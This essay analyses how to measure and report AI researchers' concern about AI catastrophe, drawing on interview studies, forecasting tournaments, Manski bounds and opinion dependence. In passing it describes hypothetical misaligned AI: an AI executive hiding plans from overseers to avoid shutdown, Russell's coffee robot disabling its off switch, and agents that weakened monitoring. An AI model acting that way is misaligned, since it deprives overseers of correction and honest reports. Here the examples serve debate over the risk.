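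Suppose specialists dismiss 1,000 warnings and ten of them are true. Historians write about five of the true ones, because disasters are memorable, but only ten of the 990 false ones. A reader of their books would conclude that a third of dismissed warnings came true, when the real figure is 1%.

People also forget true warnings. If an engineer persuades her boss to replace a cracked beam, the collapse that would have made her warning famous never happens. If Hahn and Strassmann had done their experiments ten years later, the Admiralty would have had Szilard's withdrawn patent application in its files, and few people would know that Blackett had turned him down.

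The people who write the histories are seldom neutral either. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates early warnings about 14 hazards, including asbestos (1898) and CFCs (1974). Its editors acknowledge that most of the contributors had taken part in the events they describe. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on CFCs and related gases, helped discover the ozone hole. He knew the subject as well as anybody, but people whose warnings turned out to be wrong are less likely to volunteer to write about them.

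To find out how often dismissed warnings come true, you would need a list that somebody made before knowing the results. The American earthquake council's file of 300 predictions came close to this. Browning's prediction became famous because newspapers covered it, and hardly anyone could name another.

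## See what happens when researchers do examine the argument

If Ruth spent a weekend studying the argument for AI catastrophe, she might end up worried, unmoved or more dismissive than before. Nobody can predict which, but researchers much like her have heard the argument and given their opinions of it. If nearly all of them had taken the same side, we could guess that most of the 80 experts who have never examined the argument would take that side too.

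### Ninety-seven conversations

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences. The other five came from recommendations. Gates sent cold e-mails, paid people to take part and talked to each of them on Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes, according to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022). Gates set out reasons to worry about advanced AI and asked for their reactions.

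Many of them knew as little about the subject as Ruth does. Although 76% had heard of AI safety, only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates found that most of those from the conferences hadn't thought much about the world 50 years ahead.

Gates explained two arguments using an imaginary AI chief executive whose owners tell it to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. The first was that engineers struggle to turn what people want into something a machine can optimise, so a highly intelligent system may do something dangerous that its designers never intended. The second was that the AI might notice that its plans fail when people shut it down. If people approve its plans from a one-page memo, it can leave out the awkward parts. These two arguments are close to the second and third premises of the catastrophe argument.

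Researchers were split on both arguments. Of the 95 people who responded to the first, 55 called it valid and 58 called it invalid at some point. That adds up to 113, so at least 18 people said both in the same conversation. By the same calculation, at least 15 people did so for the second argument. These researchers seem to have been forming an opinion as they talked, which is what we would expect of abstainers.

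Researchers who had heard of AI alignment were only modestly more likely to call the first argument valid. About 64% of them did, compared with about 53% of those who had never heard of it. As with Field's results, they may have been interested in the subject before they learned about it.

Some researchers who rejected the arguments thought engineers would solve these problems in the normal course of their work or catch them in testing. Others said nobody would give a powerful system such a crude goal, or that people have badly aligned goals too. Many who rejected the story about the memo expected human overseers or other AI systems to prevent that kind of thing. Each of these objections is to a particular step in the argument, so an hour of conversation was enough to turn some abstainers into doubters.

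### What a "lasting effect" might be

Gates asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview, and 24 (41%) said yes. The share among all the researchers is probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the other 39 had changed their minds, it would be 25%.

Five or six months later, Gates e-mailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

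Gates asked only whether there had been an effect, so this doesn't show that half of them became more worried. A researcher who came away sure that the worry was confused could truthfully have answered yes. Of those who had called the first argument valid, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with 60% of everyone else. None of the 12 people who did something new at work had said in the interview that they might be interested in working on alignment.

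The interviewer also mattered. Gates compares the conversations to therapy, where the relationship affects how open people are, regardless of how good the arguments are. Gates was friendly, knew the subject and worked at Stanford, which probably helped. Nobody joined the calls to argue the sceptics' case. Still, the conversations seem to have had more effect than the five-minute passages in Field's experiment, perhaps because Gates could answer objections.

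### An hour at Harvard

A more recent study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), compares the survey answers 89 people gave before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Respondents chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent.

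| How much they knew beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 2 |

All the groups began with similar estimates. By the end, the people who had known least were the most worried.

Soares was both the speaker and one of the two people reporting the results, and two experts changing their answers could easily be chance. The audience was also nothing like Ruth. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers, and the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their median answer beforehand was in the 40–60% range, whereas Grace's researchers had typically said 5%, though the Harvard respondents had to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, which probably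 raised their answers.

The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. An hour with one advocate is a weak basis for that confidence, and a good speaker on the other side might have moved them just as far in the opposite direction. In June 2023 an audience in Toronto heard both sides. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI is an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it isn't. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with Bengio's side before the debate, and the vote afterwards shifted only about three percentage points towards the sceptics.

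### Four months of argument

An hour may be too short for anyone to examine the argument properly. The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 forecasters, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives those two figures the other way round, but also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI.)

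The forecasters worked in teams to refine their estimates and reasons over four stages. The institute offered prizes for good written reasons. It couldn't wait until 2100 to find out who was right, so it also rewarded people for correctly predicting what the other forecasters would say.

By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The medians were 2.13% and 12% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

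Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much. They point out that this would be puzzling if people were carefully weighing evidence. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already think, especially when they can't be proved wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

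Some participants give a more ordinary explanation. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalls being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and often waiting more than a week for their feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another wished for calls where people could discuss their disagreements in depth. According to a third commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the end of the world, and 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup.

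The institute has since checked the short-term forecasts, and the superforecasters did badly on AI. They had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts gave 24.6%.

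These results give no good reason to prefer either group's figure for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, over the 38 questions with known answers, accuracy had almost no correlation with forecasters' views of the long-term risks. Superforecasters and experts were also about equally accurate overall, because the experts were less accurate on other subjects, such as the price of green hydrogen.

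### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute then tried a smaller and more intense format, which psychologists call an adversarial collaboration. In April and May 2023 it asked 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and 11 who were worried to work out together why they disagreed. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI or its risks. The worried group were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other people in the effective altruism movement.

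They read background material, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks. The medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024.

| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
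| Chance that AI outdoes people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Date when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of at least one severely bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group lowered its figures. Many of them said the arguments in the project weren't why they had changed their figures.

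These sceptics had certainly done the reading. The institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. A reader of the results disagreed slightly, noting that the worried group's own summary began with the point that survival requires many things to go right, and that the sceptics' summary of the worried group's case left this out. Even so, someone who has spent 80 hours on an argument and still gives its conclusion a chance of about 1 in 800 has considered it and rejected it.

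The two groups expected similar AI systems but disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics thought it would take much longer for AI to go from matching people to far surpassing them. They expected fewer systems to develop dangerous goals, thought it would remain difficult to kill everyone, and trusted society more to respond in time. The groups' forecasts of a "severely bad" outcome within a thousand years were surprisingly close, although that category included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction.

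The institute also found more general differences. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans, a cleverer species, arrived. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for predicting the future. One commenter suggested that this last difference may come from the subject, because people who expect something unprecedented have to rely on theory, while their opponents can point to the past.

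Being stubborn about AI might not be unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had worked with their opponents on other topics. About 34% said the experience had led to a change in beliefs, 24% said it hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

The institute picked these 22 people because they strongly disagreed, so we can't infer from them what Ruth would do. But their answers show that two groups can study the catastrophe argument for weeks, understand each other and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of more than 100.

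### Hinton and Bengio

The best-known changes of mind happened outside any study. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer.

Hinton had come across the argument before 2023. He talked to Bostrom at a meeting in London in 2015, and the New Yorker reported the conversation. Hinton said then that he didn't expect the machines the argument describes before 2070. When the reporter asked if people could control them, he replied that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He said he carried on with his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". So he already accepted something like the argument's fourth premise, that people could lose control, and in 2023 he changed his estimate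 of when the machines would arrive.

He changed it partly because he had seen language models do things like explain why a joke is funny, and partly because of an argument about how they learn. Thousands of copies of a model can each study different material and then share all they have learned by combining the changes to their internal settings, while people have to pass on what they know a sentence at a time. Hinton had assumed that making models more like brains would improve them, but he began to suspect that the models already had a better way of learning than brains do.

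Bengio also changed his mind, in large part because of ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. In July 2023, he told the US Senate that researchers like him had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and that he now thought it might take between a few years and a couple of decades. He too had already encountered the argument by 2019, when LeCun and Russell were debating it on Facebook and he asked LeCun how he would answer Russell.

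Bengio has since added a less flattering reason for his delay, saying in blog posts and interviews that researchers want to feel good about their work and that this made it easy for him to look the other way. His account is convincing because he is speaking about himself, but it doesn't show that other unworried researchers are doing the same. Someone who moved from worry to calm could just as sincerely say that they had once enjoyed feeling important.

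Both men knew the outline of the argument and had set it aside mainly because it seemed to concern the distant future, so neither was a clear case of non-engagement.

In later estimates, Hinton often gives a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. But in 2024 he said that his own estimate was above 50%, and that he quoted the lower range to allow for the opinions of other people he knew. Averaging his public figure with those of his unworried colleagues therefore counts some of their opinions twice.

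### LeCun and the coffee robot

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio. He has known the argument for at least as long as they have and still rejects it. In the 2019 exchange, he was answering Russell's argument that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

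Suppose the robot gets one point for delivering the coffee, and there is a 1% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it does nothing, its expected score is 0.99. If it can disable the off switch without losing any points, its expected score rises to 1, so it disables the switch. The same holds for any chance above zero, however small.

LeCun didn't dispute the calculation, but answered that a designer would have to be extremely stupid to give a powerful machine that goal without safeguards. With a five-point penalty for interfering with the switch, the robot would expect −4 points from doing so and would leave the switch alone. He also said that designers could add new safeguards whenever they noticed bad behaviour, and that a machine built specifically to stop a rogue one would beat it.

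Russell thinks this understates the problem, because designers have to foresee everything they should penalise, and a very capable system may find something they missed. LeCun expects engineers to learn what they missed from small failures, as they did with aircraft. The two men disagree about whether the failures will be small enough to learn from, and reading more of their work wouldn't settle that.

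LeCun also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that even a cat has. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company working on a different approach. AI's recent successes in mathematics make it harder to argue that today's systems can't reason, but proving a theorem doesn't show that a system understands how a cup falls off a table. Those successes also have no bearing on his point about safeguards.

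### Arguments and demonstrations

People new to the subject seem to change their views when somebody takes them through the argument, while people with settled views hardly change theirs at all. So many researchers are probably unworried partly because they haven't engaged with the argument. That can't be the whole reason, because LeCun and the institute's sceptics have examined it and are still unworried. If Ruth and the 79 others in her position sat down with Gates, they would most likely split, with many accepting a step or two and objecting to the next.

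People can also change their minds without hearing a new argument, as Hinton and Bengio did. Watching AI improve made them more confident in the first premise, and they already had some sympathy for the rest. The same news has much less effect on someone who doubts the later premises. After the tournament, the institute asked forecasters to suppose that AI able to replace human workers had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimated chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Both groups' estimates rose severalfold, but the experts' was still six times as high.

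The institute's sceptics said that theory had not persuaded them and that they wanted a demonstration. They expected to become more worried if METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group found by 2030 that AI could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. The worried group said they would relax somewhat if years passed without such a finding. Even so, the institute estimated that the answer to one of its best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

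The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 did something related to what the sceptics described, though they didn't copy themselves or escape shutdown. It would be worth asking the same 11 sceptics what they think now. We would know that any who had become more worried had been waiting for evidence. If none had, they could reasonably say that this wasn't the demonstration they had asked for, and we would have to ask them what would count as one.

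## Build the count and report it fairly

Anyone who wants a single figure for how many AI researchers are worried has to decide how to treat people like Ruth. Suppose that in a field of 1,000 researchers, 150 have examined the catastrophe argument and are worried, 100 have examined it and reject it, and 750 have never looked at it.

### From 15% to 90%

If you count the 750 researchers who have not examined the case as doubters, 150 out of 1,000 are worried, or 15%. If you leave them out, 150 out of 250 are worried, or 60%. Both percentages are correct, so one newspaper could report that few AI researchers fear a catastrophe while another reported that most of those who have studied the matter do.

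The economist Charles Manski thinks that people with missing answers should start by working out every result those answers would allow. The method, which Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, needs only one line of arithmetic here. Let w be the share of the 750 who would be worried if they examined the argument. Then

share worried = 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × w = 0.15 + 0.75w

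Nobody knows w, but it must be between 0 and 1, so the share worried must be between 15% and 90%. These limits are called Manski bounds. They are 75 percentage points apart because 75% of the answers are missing. Asking ten times as many researchers wouldn't narrow the gap if three-quarters of them hadn't examined the case either.

The 15% figure is a correct forecast of what the whole field would think after reading the case only if none of the 750 would be worried, and the 60% figure is correct only if they would react just like the people who looked. Statisticians call this second assumption "missing at random", and Manski says it is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. By the same formula, more than 350 of the 750 would have to be worried for a majority of the field to be.

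Most of the 750 may have no opinion of the argument, unlike a voter who hangs up on a pollster to keep her opinion to herself. The bounds therefore describe what researchers would think if they all examined the argument. Today, 15% have examined it and are worried, but it doesn't follow that the other 85% think it fails.

Many researchers dislike such wide ranges. The statistician William Cochran, who had helped propose a worst-case approach to missing answers in 1954, later decided that the figures it gave were too large to be useful. Manski replies that when the range is wide, people should admit that they can't conclude as much as they would like. A wide range is also a useful warning. *Bounding MrP* (2026), a paper on estimates of local public opinion, points out that the wider the bounds are, the stronger the assumptions behind any single figure must be. If the range runs from 15% to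 90%, a bare "60%" gets most of its precision from an assumption.

### Guessing what the 750 would think

You can narrow the range by asking people why they didn't look. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) does this for HIV tests in Malawi. Some results were missing because of careless record-keeping or because people had moved, and the analysis treats those people as a random sample of everyone. Suppose 300 of the 750 were too busy, and that being busy is unrelated to what they would have concluded. You can then leave them out and work with the other 700, which gives a range of 150/700 to 600/700, or 21% to 86%.

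You could get a single estimate by looking at what similar people concluded. Suppose the researchers in the invented field do two kinds of work.

| | Large models and agents | Narrow applications |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 400 | 600 |
| Examined the argument | 200 | 50 |
| Worried after examining it | 130 (65%) | 20 (40%) |
| Never looked | 200 | 550 |
| Would be worried, at the same rates | 130 | 220 |

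Adding the 350 in the last row to the 150 who are already worried gives 500, or 50% of the field. This is lower than 60% because most of the people who never looked work on narrow applications, as Ruth does, and the few people in that area who did look were less likely to be worried.

The trouble is that those 50 chose to look. If a colleague of Ruth's read Bostrom because the headlines had already alarmed him, he is a poor guide to what she would think. Let k be how many times as likely people are to look if they are the sort who would end up worried. Then

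odds of worry in the whole field = odds among those who looked ÷ k

Among the 250 who looked, the odds of being worried are 150 to 100, or 1.5. If k is 3, the odds in the whole field are 0.5, so only a third of researchers would be worried. If k is 3 within each kind of work, the estimate of 50% falls to 26%. A share as low as 15% is possible as a forecast, but it requires an extreme assumption. For the share to be that low, k would have to be 8.5, which means that every researcher who could be persuaded has already looked, along with only 100 of the other 850.

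Selection could also put k below 1 and the true share above 60%, if some people avoid the argument because they suspect it would upset them, as Bengio says he did.

Someone with a modest budget could avoid most of this guesswork by picking 50 of the 750 at random and paying them to spend a weekend studying the argument and its critics. If 20 of them ended up worried, you would expect about 300 of the 750 to be worried, which would bring the total to 45% of the whole field. That figure could easily be off by ten points either way by chance, but 35% to 55% is a much narrower range than 15% to 90%. Gates's interviews came fairly close to this design.

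### The people who ignored the survey

The same arithmetic applies to people who don't answer surveys. A reader called lilly raised this problem in the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Grace's 2024 summary of her results. She objected that only 15% of the researchers had taken part and that unconcerned ones may not have opened the survey. She pointed out that the medical journal JAMA asks for response rates above 60%.

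Paul Christiano asked how large the bias could be. About 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. If concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer, the odds of 40 to 60 would shrink to about 13 to 60, and the true share would be about 20%. He thought a factor of three implausibly large, because the invitation hadn't mentioned risk and response rates differed by at most a factor of about 1.5 between groups such as academics and people in industry. With a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the true share could be 30% or 50%.

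Manski's bounds for the same figure run from 6% to 91% because 85% of the people contacted didn't take part. Christiano's range is much narrower, but it depends on his limit on the selection effect. Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility, because stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable. Limiting the effect is still a far weaker assumption than ruling it out. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024), a study of poverty in Australia, includes the option of limiting how strongly the chance of a missing answer can depend on the answer itself.

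Worst-case assumptions about missing answers are more useful when few answers are missing. About 5% of the people who started the survey did not finish it, and about 5% of the rest skipped the second question on extinction. Grace assumed that these were the least worried people and found that the medians would still be 5%.

Christiano's limit seems reasonable for the survey, but it would be a mistake to apply it to the 750. Unlike the people who got Grace's vague invitation, anyone who picks up *Superintelligence* knows roughly what it is about, so a factor of three is much easier to believe there. Christiano considered the respondents' lack of thought about the subject a much larger complication than the low response rate.

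### Fifty silent researchers

So far the count has measured what researchers think or would think. People also use it as evidence about whether the argument is sound, and for that purpose it matters how the researchers formed their opinions.

In the earlier example, one researcher's silence had a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.95. With fifty silent researchers, it is tempting to multiply:

(0.85 / 0.95)⁵⁰ ≈ 1/260

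Their silence would then cut the odds that the argument is sound by a factor of 260, lowering a 10% chance to 0.04%. The silence of all 750 would cut the odds by a factor of about 10³⁶. Nobody should be that sure the argument is unsound just because some people were too busy to examine it.

Multiplying is correct only if each researcher decided independently. Suppose all fifty ignored the argument because they follow the same rule of ignoring predictions of doom, which people are always making. Then you can infer from one researcher's decision what the other 49 decided.

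| How the fifty decided | What happens to the odds | Your 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | Cut about 260-fold | 0.04% |
| By five rules, with ten people following each | Cut by about 43% | 6% |
| By one shared rule | Cut by about a tenth | 9% |

Dependence is the degree to which people's judgments share a cause, which makes them count for less than the same number of separate judgments. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, illustrates it with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. To find out how much a follower's agreement adds, you divide the chance that she agrees with the guru when he is right by the chance that she agrees when he is wrong. For a blind follower both chances are 100%, so the ratio is 1 and her agreement adds nothing. The same is true of a follower who agrees 80% of the time whether he is right or wrong, because the ratio is still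 1.

The fifty researchers' opinions may not be independent even if they never spoke to one another. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chick by how it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. If they all say a chick is male, you should be 90% confident, the same as if only one of them had said so. Ruth and a stranger in Osaka could likewise have picked up the same rule about failed prophecies without meeting.

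Jennifer Lackey thinks philosophers have made too much of independence. Christensen and Lackey (2013), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on disagreement, describe her as rejecting the assumption that extra people count only if their beliefs are independent. Barnett explains her case with an exam in which Chad copies an answer from Beth, who is right five times in six. Lackey agrees that Chad adds nothing if he copies blindly. But if he checks Beth's working, or at least considers whether she is any good at logic, his agreement adds something even though he got the answer from her.

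Suppose Chad catches half of Beth's mistakes and never changes a correct answer. If he agrees with her after checking her answer, the chance that she is right rises from 83% to 91%. If he had worked alone and been as reliable as Beth, his agreement would have raised it to 96%.

Barnett accepts that Chad adds something here, but explains it differently. You would have learned nothing from Chad's agreement if you could have predicted it with certainty, but before he checked, you couldn't. The difference between the two explanations hardly matters for counting researchers, because on either one you need to ask whether the person could have concluded otherwise. A researcher who asked a sceptical colleague for reasons and tested them adds a little to the colleague's opinion, but one who just picked up her department's attitude adds almost nothing.

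Nobody can work out the exact discount for a real field. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes between sharing evidence, conferring and having similar training, and all three apply to AI researchers. The standard mathematical tools can handle a few such links but fail even for a small network in which everybody talks to everybody else. Intuition is no substitute, because in experiments people overlook how much sources with the same evidence repeat each other.

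### The worried people share sources too

Suppose that 120 of the 150 worried researchers came to the subject through one community, where they read the same few books and discussed them with the same friends. Their views should get the same discount as those of the silent fifty. Each of them examined the argument rather than blindly following others, but they may all have missed the same mistake because they learned from the same books and people.

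In the earlier example, a considered acceptance had a likelihood ratio of 7 and a considered rejection had a ratio of one-third. Multiplying these ratios across 150 acceptances and 100 rejections would make the odds in favour of the argument about 10⁷⁹ times higher, which is as implausible as the result for 750 silences. If the acceptances amount to two separate judgments and the rejections also amount to two, a 10% chance that the argument is sound becomes 38%. If the acceptances amount to one and the rejections to three, it becomes 3%. The number of separate judgments behind an opinion therefore matters far more than whether 150 or 100 people hold it.

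One way to judge the community would be to count how many newcomers finish its reading list unconvinced. If almost none do, the worry of the rest is weak evidence, because you could have predicted it from their joining. If a third leave as sceptics, the worry of those who stay is better evidence, provided that more would have left had the argument been worse.

Money can also make a whole group lean the same way. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. AI companies pay many of the unworried researchers, and funders who worry about AI pay many of the worried ones.

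None of these discounts belongs in an opinion poll. A pollster who wants to know how many researchers are worried should count a follower in full, because she still has an opinion.

### Who gets how much of a vote

Suppose all 750 would answer "no" if a survey asked whether they were worried. Someone relying on experts could count every answer equally, give less weight to people who haven't studied the argument, or exclude those people altogether.

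| Vote for someone who hasn't looked | Share worried |
|---|---|
| Full | 15% |
| One-fifth | 38% |
| None | 60% |

One reason to give all 1,000 a full vote is that they know how AI works, and the first premise of the argument depends on that knowledge. Another is that the person counting can't choose the voters. But giving everyone a full vote treats a tick from somebody who has never thought about the question as equal to a judgment that took months. It also doesn't avoid selection, because people who think AI is promising are more likely to become AI researchers, as JoshuaBlake, another reader of Grace's summary, pointed out.

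Those who would exclude researchers who haven't studied the case can compare the 750 to jurors who missed the trial and so didn't hear the evidence, however intelligent they are. But excluding them discards whatever Ruth has learned from training hundreds of models. It also gives a lot of power to whoever decides what counts as study, because believers could disqualify almost any critic by adding another book to the required reading.

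Weighting researchers' votes by how much they have studied the argument is a compromise. Christensen and Lackey say that judging somebody's opinion means considering both how well she knows the evidence and arguments and how good she is at evaluating them. A researcher who hasn't read the argument may still be good at evaluating arguments, so giving her part of a vote seems fair.

Sceptics can reasonably object that weighting by study favours believers, because people who find a subject silly don't study it. Imagine 1,000 astronomers, of whom 20 have made a long study of astrology and 15 of those believe in it. If only the 20 can vote, astrology wins by three to one. Giving the other 980 a fifth of a vote each would reverse the result, but only because there are so many of them.

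The objection is weaker for AI because many people who have studied the catastrophe argument reject it, including LeCun, Thorstad, Narayanan and Kapoor. In the invented field, 40% of those who looked also reject it. But the objection still applies, because with a k of 3, the 60% among those who looked would fall to a third across the whole field, and weighting by study doesn't correct for that.

If you are using experts' opinions as evidence, weighting them by how much each expert has studied the case still seems best, as long as you also try a few values of k. The weight given to someone who hasn't examined the case should depend on why they haven't. If Ruth rejects the first premise because of what she has seen in her own models, she should get more weight than a colleague who ticked "no" to finish the survey. A journalist describing what researchers think shouldn't weight anybody, and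 can report the three groups separately.

### A checklist for reporting

Anyone publishing a figure for how many experts are worried should include four things.

1. **Who was asked.** Give the number of people contacted, how they were chosen, how many answered and what the invitation told them. Put this near the top. One of lilly's complaints was that Grace's paper first mentioned its response rate on about page 20.
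2. **What they had read.** Ask whether people can state the argument and name the step they doubt, and when they last looked at it. Grace's question about how much thought people had given the subject is a good start, but it is too broad.
3. **How silence was coded.** Say whether people who skipped the question, answered "don't know" or had never looked went down as unworried, as having no view, or as missing. Keep these groups apart in the published data so that others can recount them.
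4. **The result under at least two codings.** If the answer barely changes, readers can relax about the choice. If it goes from 15% to 60%, they need to see both numbers.

A fair report on the invented field could be short: "Of 1,000 researchers, 250 had examined the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, and 150 of those were worried. The other 750 had not examined it, and we don't know what they would think if they did. The worried share is 15% if we count those 750 as unworried and 60% if we leave them out."
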